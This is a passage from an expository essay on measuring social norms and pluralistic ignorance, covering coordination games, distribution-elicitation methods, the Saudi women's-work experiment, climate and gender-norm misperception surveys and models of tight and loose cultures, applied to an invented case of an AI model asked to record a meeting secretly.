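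In *Measuring Norms*, Aycinena, Bogliacino and Kimbrough (2022) tried to produce this bias. Participants gave their opinions about a variant of the dictator game and then predicted, for money, how others' opinions were distributed. The experimenters varied the threat of sanctions from third parties monitoring the participants, which gave people in one condition a reason to misstate their beliefs. The threat's effect was relatively small and not statistically significant. Further, unplanned analysis suggested that the bias depends on whether people are aware of the reasons to misreport. Charness and colleagues add that the guesses will be wrong too only if respondents realise that others were under the same pressure.

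This is reassuring for anonymous surveys about sharing small sums, but less so for an employer's survey on secret recording, because employees might fear for their jobs and know that their colleagues do too. A developer would be wise to have an outside organisation collect those answers and to tell respondents that the employer will never see them.

### Earning money by matching the most common rating

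Krupka and Weber's *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* introduced a method that pays people to guess how others will rate an action, instead of asking for their own opinion. In the study, 199 people in Pittsburgh and Michigan read about a dictator game and rated each possible action on a four-point scale from very socially inappropriate to very socially appropriate. The experimenters then picked one action at random and paid an extra $5 or $10 to anyone whose rating of it matched the most common one in their session.

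A respondent who thinks secret recording is fine, but expects most others to call it very inappropriate, does best in such a task by giving that rating too. Game theorists call this kind of task a coordination game. Any rating would earn everyone the payment if they all chose it, so the method assumes that a shared idea of what is appropriate gives people the most obvious way to match, known as a focal point. Krupka and Weber omitted a neutral rating because it could have become a focal point itself.

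They used the method to compare two versions of the dictator game. In the standard version, the dictator starts with $10, the other player starts with nothing, and the dictator may give away any whole number of dollars. In the "bully" version, both start with $5, and the dictator may give or take up to $5. The possible final divisions are identical, so the games should look the same to anyone who cares only about the final division. In the table, "very inappropriate" counts as −1, "somewhat inappropriate" as −1/3, "somewhat appropriate" as 1/3 and "very appropriate" as 1.

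| Final division (dictator, other player) | Action in the standard game | Average rating | Action in the bully game | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10, $0 | Give nothing | −0.80 | Take $5 | −0.90 |
| $9, $1 | Give $1 | −0.64 | Take $4 | −0.83 |
| $8, $2 | Give $2 | −0.44 | Take $3 | −0.67 |
| $7, $3 | Give $3 | −0.16 | Take $2 | −0.38 |
| $6, $4 | Give $4 | 0.14 | Take $1 | −0.09 |
| $5, $5 | Give $5 | 0.87 | Give or take nothing | 0.93 |
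| $0, $10 | Give $10 | 0.18 | Give $5 | 0.04 |

People rate an equal split as the most appropriate choice in both games, but they rate taking money as worse than failing to give it. For the $6 and $4 division, 61 per cent of those who rated the standard game chose "somewhat appropriate", while the most common rating in the bully game was "somewhat inappropriate". The differences between the games are statistically clear for the four divisions from $9 and $1 to $6 and $4, but only marginal when the dictator ends up with everything.

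Krupka and Weber used the ratings to predict what dictators would do. They assumed that a person values an action a according to

u(a) = V(π(a)) + γN(a),

where π(a) is the money the person ends up with, V is how much that money is worth to them, N(a) is the average rating of the action, and γ is how much they care about acting appropriately. To see how this works, take V to be simply the number of dollars, and consider someone with a γ of 2.85. In the standard game, keeping everything is worth 10 − 0.80 × 2.85 = 7.72 to this person and an equal split 5 + 0.87 × 2.85 = 7.48, so they keep everything. In the bully game the values are 7.44 and 7.65, so they leave the money equally divided.

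The ratings therefore imply that more people will choose the equal split in the bully game, and that a larger share of the rest will take everything, because taking only part of the money gains less approval than giving a small gift. Both predictions held when 106 other students played for real money. From this and earlier experiments, Krupka and Weber estimated that people would give up about $5 to do something socially appropriate rather than inappropriate.

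#### Doubts about the coordination game

It is unclear which belief the game measures. A player who wants to match has to guess what others will guess rather than what they approve of. Görges and Nosenzo point out that players could continue this reasoning indefinitely. Because the instructions talk about social appropriateness, most players may report what they believe others approve of, but the payment does not require it.

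Players could also use a focal point that has nothing to do with norms. Fallucchi and Nosenzo (2020), in *The Coordinating Power of Social Norms*, tested this by adding faces of different sizes to the rating scale, including oversized smileys that made one rating stand out. Ratings hardly changed where there was a clear norm, but were easier to sway where people agreed less. Charness and colleagues report that a second study did not reproduce the distortion. The possibility still matters for norms about new technology, because people may not yet agree on what is acceptable.

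*Measuring social norm variation across contexts* (Huffman, Kohno and colleagues, 2025) reports a repetition of the comparison, run in 2024 with 751 people in the US. Participants again rated taking as less appropriate than not giving. Across the five divisions that favour the dictator, the average difference was 0.22 in the paid coordination game and 0.43 among people who gave their own rating for no bonus. Nearly half the people in the coordination conditions misunderstood the task at first, compared with fewer than one in ten of those who gave their own rating. Uncertainty about how others will answer may push ratings closer together, in which case the coordination game would understate how much a norm differs between situations.

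The people who gave their own ratings were told to judge what most people would agree is right, so their answers are not purely personal beliefs. Their ratings predicted the original students' choices best, but by a small margin. Charness and colleagues describe another comparison, by Aycinena and his co-authors, in which ratings from the coordination game predicted behaviour best, but that comparison did not include the bully game. It is too early to choose a method based on these results.

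Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2014), in a paper also called *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, tested whether ratings depend on the rater's role and found that dictators, recipients and uninvolved people rated giving in much the same way. If the same is true of recording meetings, the expectations of the person recording would be a fair guide to those of the people recorded. But norms about dividing money are unusually well established, so a developer would need to check this for meetings.

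### Asking about the whole range of opinion

An average rating may not match any rater's opinion. In the standard game, giving away all $10 has an average rating of 0.18, which suggests mild approval, but 43 per cent of raters chose "very appropriate" and 26 per cent chose "very inappropriate". Raters may have been unsure what others think, or they may have known of two competing norms and disagreed about which was more common. One rating per person cannot distinguish these explanations, so newer methods ask each respondent to estimate how opinions are distributed across a population.

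In Eugen Dimant's version, respondents spread ten points over the possible answers, placing more points on the answers they think more likely. The payment follows a quadratic scoring rule, which rewards people for stating their real degree of confidence. As Charness and colleagues set it out, a respondent earns

0.5 + p − 0.5 × S

dollars, where p is the share of points on the answer that turns out to be correct, and S is the sum of the squares of all the shares. Take someone who thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the correct answer is "one should ask" and a 40 per cent chance that it is "no need to ask". Splitting the points 6 to 4 makes S equal to 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52. The respondent then earns 84 cents if "one should ask" is correct and 64 cents otherwise, or 76 cents on average. Putting all ten points on "one should ask" earns either a dollar or nothing, which averages 60 cents.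 Honesty pays best, though only for people who want the highest average and don't mind risk.

In Schmidt's version of the coordination game, each person spreads 100 tokens over the four ratings of an action. Each token on the rating that receives the most tokens earns 20 cents, up to 20 euros. A respondent who cared only about average earnings would put every token on the rating they thought most likely to win, so spreading tokens shows caution as well as uncertainty. Schmidt found that people comply less with a norm when they are less certain of it.

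Other methods pay respondents according to how much their predicted distribution overlaps with the actual one. If a respondent predicts that 70 per cent of colleagues favour asking and 30 per cent don't, and the true figures are 40 and 60, the overlap is 40 + 30 = 70 per cent, so the respondent has a 70 per cent chance of winning a prize. Aycinena and his co-authors use this rule in a method where people divide 100 tokens among actions by moral worth, then predict how ten others divided theirs.

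Panizza and colleagues ask respondents to draw each norm they think exists in a group, up to ten, by marking every action as appropriate, inappropriate or neither. Respondents then estimate how many people out of 100 would endorse each drawing. Their payment depends on how well their estimates overlap with the average estimates of others. Even for the dictator game, people drew four or five norms on average.

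In the office, an employee might draw one norm that forbids all secret recording and assign 60 of 100 colleagues to it. The employee might then draw a second norm that allows secret recording among colleagues but not with clients, and assign the other 40 to that. An assistant would learn from these drawings that almost nobody defends secretly recording clients, even though the office is divided about internal meetings.

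### Choosing a method

The table draws mainly on the review by Charness and colleagues, who consider every method that pays for answers harder to run than an ordinary survey.

| Method | What it measures | Cost and difficulty | Several coexisting norms | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid question about others | What people say others approve of | Lowest | Answers may vary, but the reason is unclear | People may project their own view onto others |
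| Two-step method | Personal normative beliefs and normative expectations | Moderate; two rounds of questions and a bonus | Easy to miss, especially with a yes-or-no question about one action | Possible when all the actions are acceptable |
| Coordination game | The rating that people expect others to choose | High; one round, but hard to explain | Hard to tell two norms from one norm that allows two actions | Low rate |
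| Spreading points or tokens | Each person's belief about the range of opinion | Moderate; complicated payment | Can reveal them | Little tested; tokens divided among actions cannot show whether all are acceptable or all are wrong |
| Drawing norms | How many norms people think exist, and how much support each has | High; long and demanding | Best suited to finding them | Little tested; the task may encourage people to invent norms |

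For the recording case, the two-step method with four ratings seems best, because it is the only one in the table that directly shows the gap between the 60 who favour asking and the 25 who their colleagues think favour it. A small pilot in which people draw norms would show whether the office has several groups with different norms. If employees could not safely give their own opinion, the coordination game would be preferable, although it would not show that 60 favour asking.

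### Vignettes on either side of a legal line

These methods can also show what changes a norm. In *Law and Norms*, Lane, Nosenzo and Sonderegger (2021) used them with about 5,800 people in the UK and China to test whether laws affect norms. This is hard to test because laws and norms influence each other, and a change in public opinion can alter both. Lane and colleagues therefore chose laws with exact limits. For example, selling alcohol to someone a month under 18 is practically the same act as selling it to someone a month over 18. If the first sale gets much lower ratings, the law is the likely cause.

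Each respondent read only one version of each situation, and ten unrelated vignettes disguised the study's focus on legal limits. In every version, the person described knew the limit. The table shows the drop in the average rating, on the scale from −1 to 1, across the main experiment's three UK samples, which contained 1,248 people in total. Some used the coordination game, and others used the two-step method.

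| Situation | Just legal | Just illegal | Drop in average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age of consent | One month over the limit | One month under | 0.74 to 0.96 |
| Selling alcohol to a young customer | 18 years and 1 month | 17 years and 11 months | 0.86 to 1.10 |
| Carrying undeclared cash into the country | €100 below the limit | €100 above | 0.86 to 0.97 |
| Driving after drinking | 0.079% blood alcohol | 0.081% | 0.38 to 0.61 |
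| Driving on a motorway | 69 mph | 71 mph | 0.27 to 0.78 |

In the top three situations, a trivial difference in conduct that crossed the legal limit lowered the rating by between a third and just over half of the scale. Differences of the same size on one side of the limit had hardly any effect. Lane and colleagues separated this drop from any gradual trend by fitting one line to the ratings of legal conduct and another to those of illegal conduct, then measuring the gap between the lines at the limit. The gap was smaller for the two driving offences, and for speeding it was not distinguishable from zero among students.

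The two-step method, which removes the incentive to coordinate, produced similar drops. This suggests that respondents in the coordination game were not using legality merely as a way to match one another. Lane and colleagues also ran a version with 1,554 people in which the vignettes mentioned an unofficial limit, such as a petition's proposal to raise the motorway limit to 75 mph. In seven of ten tests, ratings did not change significantly at the unofficial limit. The drop was about as large as at the legal limit in only one test, for drink-driving under the two-step method.

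Lane and colleagues think that a law affects the norm partly by changing what an act reveals about a person. Someone who knowingly crosses a legal line accepts the risk of punishment and a criminal record, and observers judge them by that. In a further experiment, 2,767 people read the same situations and generally expected a person who had narrowly broken the law to be less honest and less trustworthy than one who had narrowly kept it. The driving laws may have less effect because people think that drivers often break them by accident and that the police can't measure the offence precisely.

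The pattern was different among 248 Chinese students. The law had its strongest effects on norms about undeclared cash and speeding, and no statistically significant effect on those about drink-driving. A developer therefore cannot assume that a law that shapes a norm in one country will shape it in another.

To apply this to recording, a researcher could add a fourth feature to Dana's vignettes, whether the law requires everyone's consent or only one participant's. That would make 16 versions. The result might exaggerate the law's effect in real offices, because most workers in the Kolmogorov survey did not know such laws exist. Lane and colleagues' results also don't show how quickly a norm follows a new law, because their respondents judged conduct under laws already in force.

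### What a developer can use, and what needs people

A developer could adopt the factorial design unchanged, along with the separate questions about conduct, personal opinion and the opinions of others. Charness and colleagues provide ready-made scripts for the methods they review. The eight versions can also test the assistant itself. If its advice doesn't change when a client joins the meeting, it is probably ignoring a feature that matters. The overlap rule is a simple way to score the assistant's estimates. The assistant predicts what share of people will choose each rating, and the developer calculates how much the predicted distribution overlaps with the real one.

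The real distribution has to come from human respondents. Paying people to match one another works because people who share a norm can use it to coordinate. Copies of one language model could match perfectly because they had the same training, so their agreement would not be evidence of any office's norms. The developer would also have to make sure the respondents had not used a language model to write their answers.

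Those respondents have to belong to the group being studied, and the survey has to tell them which group to think about. Charness and colleagues report that people with different identities, such as Republicans and Democrats, used their own group's norms in the coordination game only when the experiment drew attention to that identity. For Dana's meetings, the developer would need to survey colleagues and clients separately and ask each group what its own members expect.

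A large company could afford this kind of survey. For its 2021 sample, the UK study paid every participant £1.88 and gave a fifth of those who made paid guesses the chance to earn another £30. At those rates, surveying 800 people would cost at most about £6,300, plus the survey company's fees. Covering many kinds of request and many countries would multiply that cost. No survey will have included the six people in a particular meeting, so the assistant would still have to judge which surveyed situation most resembles theirs.

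## When most people misjudge what others think

In the office of 100, 60 employees think people should ask before recording, but the average guess is that only 25 do. That average is enough to show that most employees guessed too low. The 100 guesses add up to 2,500, and if 42 employees had guessed 60 or more, their guesses alone would total at least 2,520. So at least 59 employees guessed too low.

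In pluralistic ignorance, most members of a group misjudge what most of the others privately think. Geiger, Imada and colleagues, in *Understanding the role of pluralistic ignorance in biodiversity conservation*, distinguish an absolute form from a relative one. In the absolute form, people mistake a majority view for a minority view or the reverse, as the employees do. In the relative form, they underestimate a majority but still recognise it as one. In a Mexican sample, for example, 93 per cent agreed that biodiversity is declining at least partly because of humans, but on average people guessed that 66 per cent did. Both terms describe groups, so a single employee who guesses 25 is just mistaken.

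False consensus is the tendency to overestimate how many people share one's view. In an Australian study by Leviston and colleagues (2013), the roughly 5 per cent of people who denied that climate change was happening thought that more than 40 per cent agreed with them. In the same survey, the majority, who accepted that humans cause climate change, underestimated how many people shared their view, so both errors can occur in one population.

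In an ordinary disagreement, people don't misjudge what others think. If 50 employees wanted people to ask before recording, 50 didn't, and everyone knew about the split, they would disagree about recording but have no misperception to correct.

People can also conceal their views deliberately, which the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification. This often causes pluralistic ignorance, but either can occur without the other. In a dictatorship, everyone might praise the ruler insincerely while knowing that everyone else is insincere too. Conversely, people can be open about their views and still misjudge one another if opinion has changed recently and their guesses are out of date.

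### How the error sustains itself

Suppose an employee would prefer to ask before recording a meeting but thinks few colleagues agree. To avoid looking fussy, she records without asking. Her colleagues notice, conclude that she sees nothing wrong with it, and do the same in their own meetings. She then takes this as a sign that they approve. She knows she kept quiet out of embarrassment but doesn't consider that they may have done so too. Everyone now has more evidence for the false belief that few colleagues would prefer to ask, even though nobody has lied. An AI agent that learned the office's norms only by watching would make the same mistake.

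The process can start from an initial silence alone. *The Evolution of Pluralistic Ignorance* (Lütz and Wardil, 2024) gives the example of a difficult lecture after which no student asks a question, because each takes the others' silence to mean that they understood. In the paper's computer model, every group starts out inactive, and its members then either show their own inclination or copy what others are doing. When people copied too much, the gap between private and public views closed because they had come to prefer inaction themselves. A shrinking gap is therefore not always an improvement, since private opinion may have moved towards the false norm.

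The psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller (1993) asked Princeton undergraduates how comfortable they felt with drinking on campus, and how comfortable the average student felt. On an 11-point scale, the students put themselves at about 5.3 on average and the average student at about 7.0. If they described themselves honestly, they overestimated how comfortable other students were. When Prentice and Miller followed students through a semester in a later study, the men's attitudes moved towards what they had wrongly taken to be the norm, while the women's did not.

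### Saudi husbands and their neighbours

*Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) gives better evidence that this kind of error affects what people do. It reports an experiment with 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, where husbands commonly make the final decision on whether their wives take a job. The men attended in groups of 30 from the same area, and each knew about 15 of the other 29. Answering anonymously on their phones, they said whether women should be allowed to work outside the home and guessed how many of the others would agree. The closest guess won a $20 gift card. Overall, 87 per cent agreed, but the average guess was 63 per cent, and 72 per cent of the men guessed too low.

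The men's guesses leaned towards their own opinions. On average, supporters guessed that about 19 of the other 29 were supporters, and opponents guessed about 13. Even the supporters' average was well below the true figure of about 25.

The experimenters then showed a random half of the men the true result for their session. Afterwards every man chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matches women with jobs. Three to five months later, interviewers reached about three-quarters of the men by phone.

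| Outcome | Men not told the true figure | Men told the true figure |
|---|---|---|
| Signed his wife up | 23.5% | 32.0% |
| Signed her up, among men who had not guessed too high | 21.4% | 33.5% |
| Wife later applied for a job outside the home | 5.8% | 16.2% |
| Wife later had an interview for one | 1.1% | 5.8% |
| Wife employed outside the home at follow-up | 7.4% | 9.4% |
| Average guess at neighbours' support, at follow-up | 43.9% | 56.6% |

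The difference in employment is too small to distinguish from chance, and the follow-up figures rely on husbands' reports. But the other effects are large for a single chart shown on a phone. They probably came from changed beliefs about other men rather than persuasion, since Bursztyn and colleagues found the same effect on sign-ups among men who already supported women working.

The 87 per cent may have given the answer they thought researchers wanted. To test this, the team ran a list experiment in a national survey of about 1,500 men. Respondents saw a list of policy positions and reported only how many they supported, so nobody could tell which ones. Half of the respondents saw an extra item about women working. For example, if the average were 1.9 positions without that item and 2.7 with it, 80 per cent must have supported it. The method put support at 80 per cent, compared with 82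 per cent when the question was direct.

The result still depends on the question. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a survey of students at King Saud University, largely reproduced the underestimation with the same questions, but found markedly different patterns with questions about how women's work affects the family. A man can think that women should be allowed to work and also that it would be bad for his children, so an assistant that relied on the first answer alone would get too simple a picture.

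### Errors about climate change and affirmative action

In 2021 and 2022, interviewers asked nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries whether they would give 1 per cent of their household income every month to fight global warming, and how many out of 100 people in their country would do the same. Anthropocene Magazine's *You're probably underestimating the willingness of your fellow citizens to act* (2024) reports that 69 per cent said they would, but the average guess was 43 per cent. Only 30 per cent believed that a majority of people in their country were willing. People underestimated how many would give in every country.

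Part of the gap may come from the way people guess percentages, since they tend to overestimate small shares and underestimate large ones. But that bias alone would put guesses between 50 and 69 per cent, and the average guess was 43. A more serious doubt is that respondents could say yes without having to pay. If some of the 69 per cent who said yes would not pay, a guess of 43 per cent was closer to the share who would pay than to the share who said they would. The guesses also concern what others are willing to do, so they are closer to empirical expectations than to normative ones. The Saudi guesses are normative expectations, because they concern what other men think women should be allowed to do.

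People may underestimate or overestimate support for a norm. *How Are Gender Norms Perceived?* (Bursztyn, Cappelen and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 66,214 people in 60 countries about women's freedom to work and about giving women priority when hiring for leadership positions. In every country, people underestimated support for the freedom to work. They underestimated support for priority in hiring in less gender-equal countries but overestimated it in more equal ones. Two habits were enough to explain the pattern. People gave too much weight to minority views and exaggerated the differences between men and women. An assistant therefore can't correct perceived norms by adding a fixed number of points, or assume that actual opinion is always more liberal than people think.

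In *Misperceptions about Others*, Bursztyn and Yang (2021) reviewed 79 papers and included 51 in their main analysis. They counted a guess as correct if it fell within half a standard deviation of the truth. More than half the respondents guessed correctly for only a fifth of the beliefs studied, and more than three-quarters guessed wrong for over 30 per cent of the beliefs.

The errors were also lopsided. Bursztyn and Yang divided the number of people who erred in the more common direction by the number who erred in the other, so a ratio of 1 means the errors are balanced. The ratio was close to 1 in only about a tenth of the papers, above 1.5 in about 80 per cent, and above 2.5 in more than half. Averaging many guesses would cancel most of the error if people guessed carelessly but without bias, but when most people err in the same direction, a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate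 of the wrong number. Paying people for accuracy made no systematic difference, so the paid methods that economists use to measure normative expectations will reproduce the error. Those methods are meant to do so, because a normative expectation is a belief, whether or not it is true.

These figures may exaggerate how common such errors are, because researchers probably choose topics where they expect to find errors, and journals may prefer surprising results. People were more accurate about their own group than about outsiders, but that comparison relies on eight papers, most of them about American Democrats and Republicans.

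### A model of tight and loose cultures

*The cultural evolution of pluralistic ignorance*, published in PNAS by Gavrilets, Karl and Gelfand (2026), models how these errors grow and fade. It compares tight cultures, where norms are strict and dissent is costly, with loose cultures, which tolerate more deviation. Each person can publicly support a new norm (x = 1), support the old one (x = −1) or stay out of it (x = 0), and chooses whichever gives the highest value of

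u = bx − c|x| + k₁yx + k₂ỹx.

Here b is the benefit of the new norm and c is the cost of taking a public position. The person's own attitude is y, which runs from −1 for the old norm to 1 for the new one, and ỹ is the person's estimate of the average attitude. The weight k₁ is how much the person cares about acting on their own view, and k₂ is how much they care about fitting in. In the model, k₂ is larger in tight cultures and k₁ is larger in loose ones.

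Suppose the new norm is asking before recording. Someone favours asking (y = 0.5) but believes that colleagues lean slightly against it (ỹ = −0.3), and b and c are both 0.2. The weights below are invented.

| Choice | Tight office (k₁ = 0.2, k₂ = 0.8) | Loose office (k₁ = 0.8, k₂ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Support asking | −0.14 | 0.34 |
| Stay out of it | 0 | 0 |
| Support silent recording | −0.26 | −0.74 |

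The same person speaks up in the loose office and says nothing in the tight one.

After each round of the simulations, people adjust both their own attitudes and their beliefs about others' attitudes. Their own attitudes often change first. Early on, too few people have changed their behaviour for anyone to notice, so beliefs about the group lag behind even if everybody is honest. The gap between actual attitudes and beliefs about them grows and then shrinks. It peaks sooner and higher in loose cultures than in tight ones, where it develops more slowly and lasts longer. It eventually vanishes in both, at least where everyone can observe everyone else, but it can persist locally if people see only their own circle.

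For loose cultures, Gavrilets and colleagues therefore recommend stressing the benefits of the new norm, which changes attitudes quickly, and publishing accurate polls so that people's beliefs about others catch up. For tight cultures, they recommend making it safer to speak, for example through anonymity or legal protection. In the example, lowering c from 0.2 to 0.05 raises the value of supporting asking in the tight office from −0.14 to 0.01, just enough for the person to speak up.

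This remedy can backfire because c is the cost of supporting either norm. If the same person thought colleagues were more strongly against asking (ỹ = −0.5), the lower cost would lead them to publicly defend silent recording, against their own view. Anonymity might prevent this if it also reduced the pressure to fit in.

The equation also suggests that accurate information should matter in tight cultures, perhaps more than in loose ones. Raising ỹ from −0.3 to 0.2 adds 0.40 to the value of supporting asking in the tight office but only 0.10 in the loose one. The simulations don't test this kind of announcement, but the Saudi result would fit this prediction if Saudi Arabia counts as a tight culture.

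The model uses no data, and some of its results follow closely from its assumptions. For instance, it assumes that in loose cultures a benefit changes people's own attitudes more than their beliefs about others, which helps to produce the lag. Its time steps have no fixed length. The paper estimates that 500 steps could be two or three months for a daily habit such as recycling, or 10 to 40 years for attitudes to abortion. The model's predictions about remedies are reasonable hypotheses for an assistant's developer to test, but they don't yet justify treating users in different countries differently.

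### Two accurate surveys, two different norms

Suppose one research team in Riyadh asks men whether they accept women working outside the home, and another asks them what other men think. The first reports that 87 per cent accept it, and the second reports 63 per cent. Both figures could be accurate, but if each team published its own as "support for the norm", readers might suspect an error.

| Group and view | Survey of private views | Survey of perceived views |
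|---|---|---|
| Employees in the invented office: one should ask before recording | 60% | 25% |
| Young married men in Riyadh: women should be allowed to work outside the home | 87% | 63% |
| People in 125 countries: willing to give 1% of income to fight climate change | 69% | 43% |

Averaging the two figures makes things worse, because the Saudi average would be 75 per cent, which is neither what the men think nor what they believe others think. A language model trained on both kinds of survey could produce such a number if the surveys' descriptions didn't clearly distinguish people's own views from their beliefs about others' views. To reproduce the climate survey, it would have to predict both the 69 and the 43 and match each to the right question.

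The choice of method matters for the same reason. The coordination game measures something close to the perceived norm, an anonymous opinion poll measures private views, and the two-step method measures both.

Even when a poll asks for private views, people may not say what they think. Bursztyn and Yang point out that when a topic carries stigma, people's answers about others may be closer to the truth than their answers about themselves. A list experiment in the office would help check whether the 60 is too high.

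### What the assistant should do about the recording

The user still wants to record a meeting with five colleagues without telling them. An assistant that knows both figures could follow one of three policies.

If it follows the perceived norm, it records and says nothing. Probably nobody will complain. But if the five colleagues are drawn at random from the office, the chance that none of them thinks one should ask is only about 1 per cent (0.4 multiplied by itself five times). Someone who believed that 25 per cent of the office thinks one should ask would put that chance at about 24 per cent.

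If the AI system follows private opinion, it asks before recording, or declines to record until the user has asked. That seems right here, but following private opinion is less attractive as a general rule. Colleagues who wrongly think that nobody cares may find the user's request odd. More seriously, private opinion can be worse than the perceived norm. If most employees would privately rather not work with foreigners, but each believes that the others would condemn this, their mistake protects the foreigners.

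The third policy is to report both what people do and what they think. The assistant could tell the user that most people here record without asking and assume that few colleagues object, but that 60 out of 100 said in a survey that one should ask. An honest user who had misjudged colleagues would then have a reason to change the instruction, but a dishonest user would learn that silent recording is unlikely to draw complaints. The five colleagues have no say in what the user does with the information.

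Reporting both figures is therefore a good way to advise the user, but it isn't enough to decide what the assistant itself should do to other people. In the recording case, the assistant should give both figures and still decline to record secretly. The perceived norm can still help with wording the request. Where people expect nobody to ask, "I'd like to record this for my notes, is that all right with everyone?" will seem less strange than a formal request for consent.

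Most offices will have no survey, so the assistant will know neither figure and should say so. Misperceptions are common, but that is not enough evidence to claim that there is a silent majority in a group nobody has polled.

### Publishing the true figure is itself an intervention

An assistant that reports the 60 changes what users believe about their colleagues and may therefore change the norm, so someone might object that it is no longer just measuring. Keeping quiet isn't neutral either, because it leaves a false belief in place and, if the assistant also records silently, reinforces it. But deliberately trying to shift opinion is different from failing to correct an error, and the difference matters more for an assistant that talks to everybody in the office than for one colleague with a poll result.

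Correcting a misperception also does not always help. Bursztyn and Yang leave open whether people should always learn the truth about one another, and ask whether some misperceptions, such as those about racial tolerance, could lead to better behaviour. If an assistant volunteered the true figure to the employees who wrongly believe that their colleagues would condemn prejudice, it could make prejudice easier to express. But if it deliberately kept up the false belief, it would be deceiving its users, and they would have good reason to distrust everything else it told them about other people.

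A reasonable compromise is for the assistant to report the figure accurately when a user asks or when it bears on what the user is about to do, and to include the survey's date, the question and the number of people surveyed. The assistant need not volunteer majority views otherwise. It should avoid reporting results for groups so small that the user could work out who said what.

The effect of telling people what others think varies widely. Bursztyn and Yang found that, in all but one of the experiments they compared, giving people information moved their beliefs in the intended direction, and in about half it moved them at least halfway to the truth. Behaviour was harder to change. They measured the change by the persuasion rate, roughly the share of people not already doing something who start because of the information. For sign-ups in the Saudi experiment, it is (32.0 − 23.5) / (100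 − 23.5), or about 11 per cent. The rates ranged from zero to 50 per cent, and about half were above 10 per cent. But most of the high rates came from experiments that measured behaviour immediately, and many of those that measured it later found little or no effect.

The Saudi men's wives were still applying for more jobs months later, so lasting effects are possible. Discussion may also help. Schroeder and Prentice (1998), in *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students*, had one group of new students discuss how they misjudge one another's comfort with drinking and another discuss how an individual makes decisions about drinking. Four to six months later, the first group reported drinking less than the second.

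These successes contrast with the results of a larger study of climate opinion, *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* (Geiger, Köhler and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 3,653 people in 11 countries. Respondents underestimated how many of their compatriots held pro-climate views, by between 7.5 percentage points in Indonesia and 20.8 in Brazil. Showing some of them the real figure for their country largely failed to change outcomes such as willingness to alter one's lifestyle or support for government action. The only sign of an effect was a slightly greater willingness to express a pro-climate opinion, of 0.05 on a standardised scale, with a 90 per cent interval from −0.02 to 0.11, which includes zero.

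Several differences could explain why the Saudi correction worked and this one mostly did not. The Saudi men learned about people from their own area, many of whom they knew, while the climate respondents learned about a whole country. Fear of disapproval may have been the main thing stopping husbands who already supported women working, so removing it let them act. People who fly or eat meat have other reasons to continue, such as the price of train tickets, and learning that most people believe in climate change doesn't remove those reasons. Geiger and colleagues also note that many earlier experiments on environmental topics used invented figures, which may have been more optimistic than the truth and so produced larger effects.

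The first two explanations are consistent with Bicchieri's definition. It implies that correcting people's beliefs about others should change their behavior only if their preferences depend on those beliefs and the others are their reference group.

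## Telling a real shift from survey noise

If the office of 100 repeated its survey a year later, four things could have changed: how many people record without asking, how many privately think one should ask, and what employees believe about each. These could change at different times. If the firm installed software that announces every recording, conduct would change overnight and empirical expectations within a few meetings, while private views might stay the same. If a transcript leaked and embarrassed someone, private views might change at once, but employees wouldn't notice the change in each other until people spoke up.

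### Which of the four moves first

Szekely, Lipari and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence from a long-term experiment that collective risks change social norms*, measured all four every day for four weeks. Online, 286 people in Spain played one round a day in groups of six, which the experimenters reshuffled each time. Each player received 100 points and chose how many to put into a common pot. If the group put in at least 300, its members kept the points they had left; otherwise, they risked losing them. The risk was 90 per cent in one half of the experiment and 60 per cent in the other, switching at round 15. Each day the players also stated how much one ought to contribute, and they could earn money by correctly guessing what others would contribute and what others thought one ought to contribute.

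When the risk rose, average payments rose immediately to 52.3 points, close to the other session's 51.9 under high risk. Payments adjusted slowly when the risk fell. They averaged 49.3 in the first low-risk round, compared with 46.7 in the other session's last low-risk round, and then declined by about a third of a point per day. Szekely and colleagues concluded that the stronger norms formed under high risk had slowed the change.

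That conclusion did not hold when Vriens, Szekely and colleagues repeated the experiment with 293 new people in June 2020, as reported in *Assessing the effects of pandemic risk on cooperation and social norms* (2024). This time payments dropped as soon as the risk fell, to 45.2 points, well below the comparison value of 50.0. Living through a pandemic may have taught the 2020 players to relax when a risk recedes, but Vriens and colleagues could not test this. An assistant's developer should not assume that norms fade slowly once the reason for them has gone.

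The two runs agree better about expectations. The table gives the average guess, in points, before and after the switch.

| Run | Change in risk | What others will pay | What others think one ought to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Rose | 49.6 to 51.6 | 51.6 to 51.7 |
| 2018 | Fell | 53.2 to 50.2 | 53.4 to 51.2 |
| 2020 | Rose | 51.0 to 51.7 | 52.4 to 51.7 |
| 2020 | Fell | 52.8 to 47.8 | 53.2 to 49.7 |

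When the risk fell, empirical expectations dropped more than normative expectations in both runs. When it rose in 2018, empirical expectations went up by two points and normative expectations hardly moved. This is probably because players saw after each round what the others had paid, but not what the others thought. Nobody tested whether the two moved by different amounts, so this is only a plausible reading of the averages.

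Normative expectations can matter a great deal even while they lag behind. On some days players said what they would pay under each combination of expectations. In 2018 they would pay an average of 43.6 points if most others paid at least 50 but few thought people should, and 48.7 if few others paid that much but most thought people should. Bicchieri and Xiao found the reverse among players in the dictator game.

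The order also varies outside the laboratory. In *Descriptive norms caused increases in mask wearing during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Heiman, Claessens and colleagues (2023) followed 915 US adults through 18 surveys over two years. Mask wearing and both kinds of expectation rose and fell together as official guidance changed. When participants' estimates of how common masks were rose above their usual level, they tended to wear one more often by the next survey. On average, an unusually strong belief that others approved of masks predicted no such increase. Heiman and colleagues controlled for personal beliefs, demographics and politics, and they call the first effect causal. But a local outbreak could produce the same pattern by first changing what people see around them and later changing what they do.

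In *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage*, Tankard and Paluck (2017) surveyed 1,063 people in five waves around the US Supreme Court's 2015 ruling for same-sex marriage. People came to think that others were more supportive, but their own attitudes did not change. According to Behavioral Scientist's *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans’ Views Toward Abortion Change?*, the jump in perceived support was twice as large as the rise in personal support over the previous 15 years. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Supreme Court Ruling on Gay Marriage Changed Perception of Norms*, Tankard attributes the stability of people's own opinions to their other commitments, such as religious ones.

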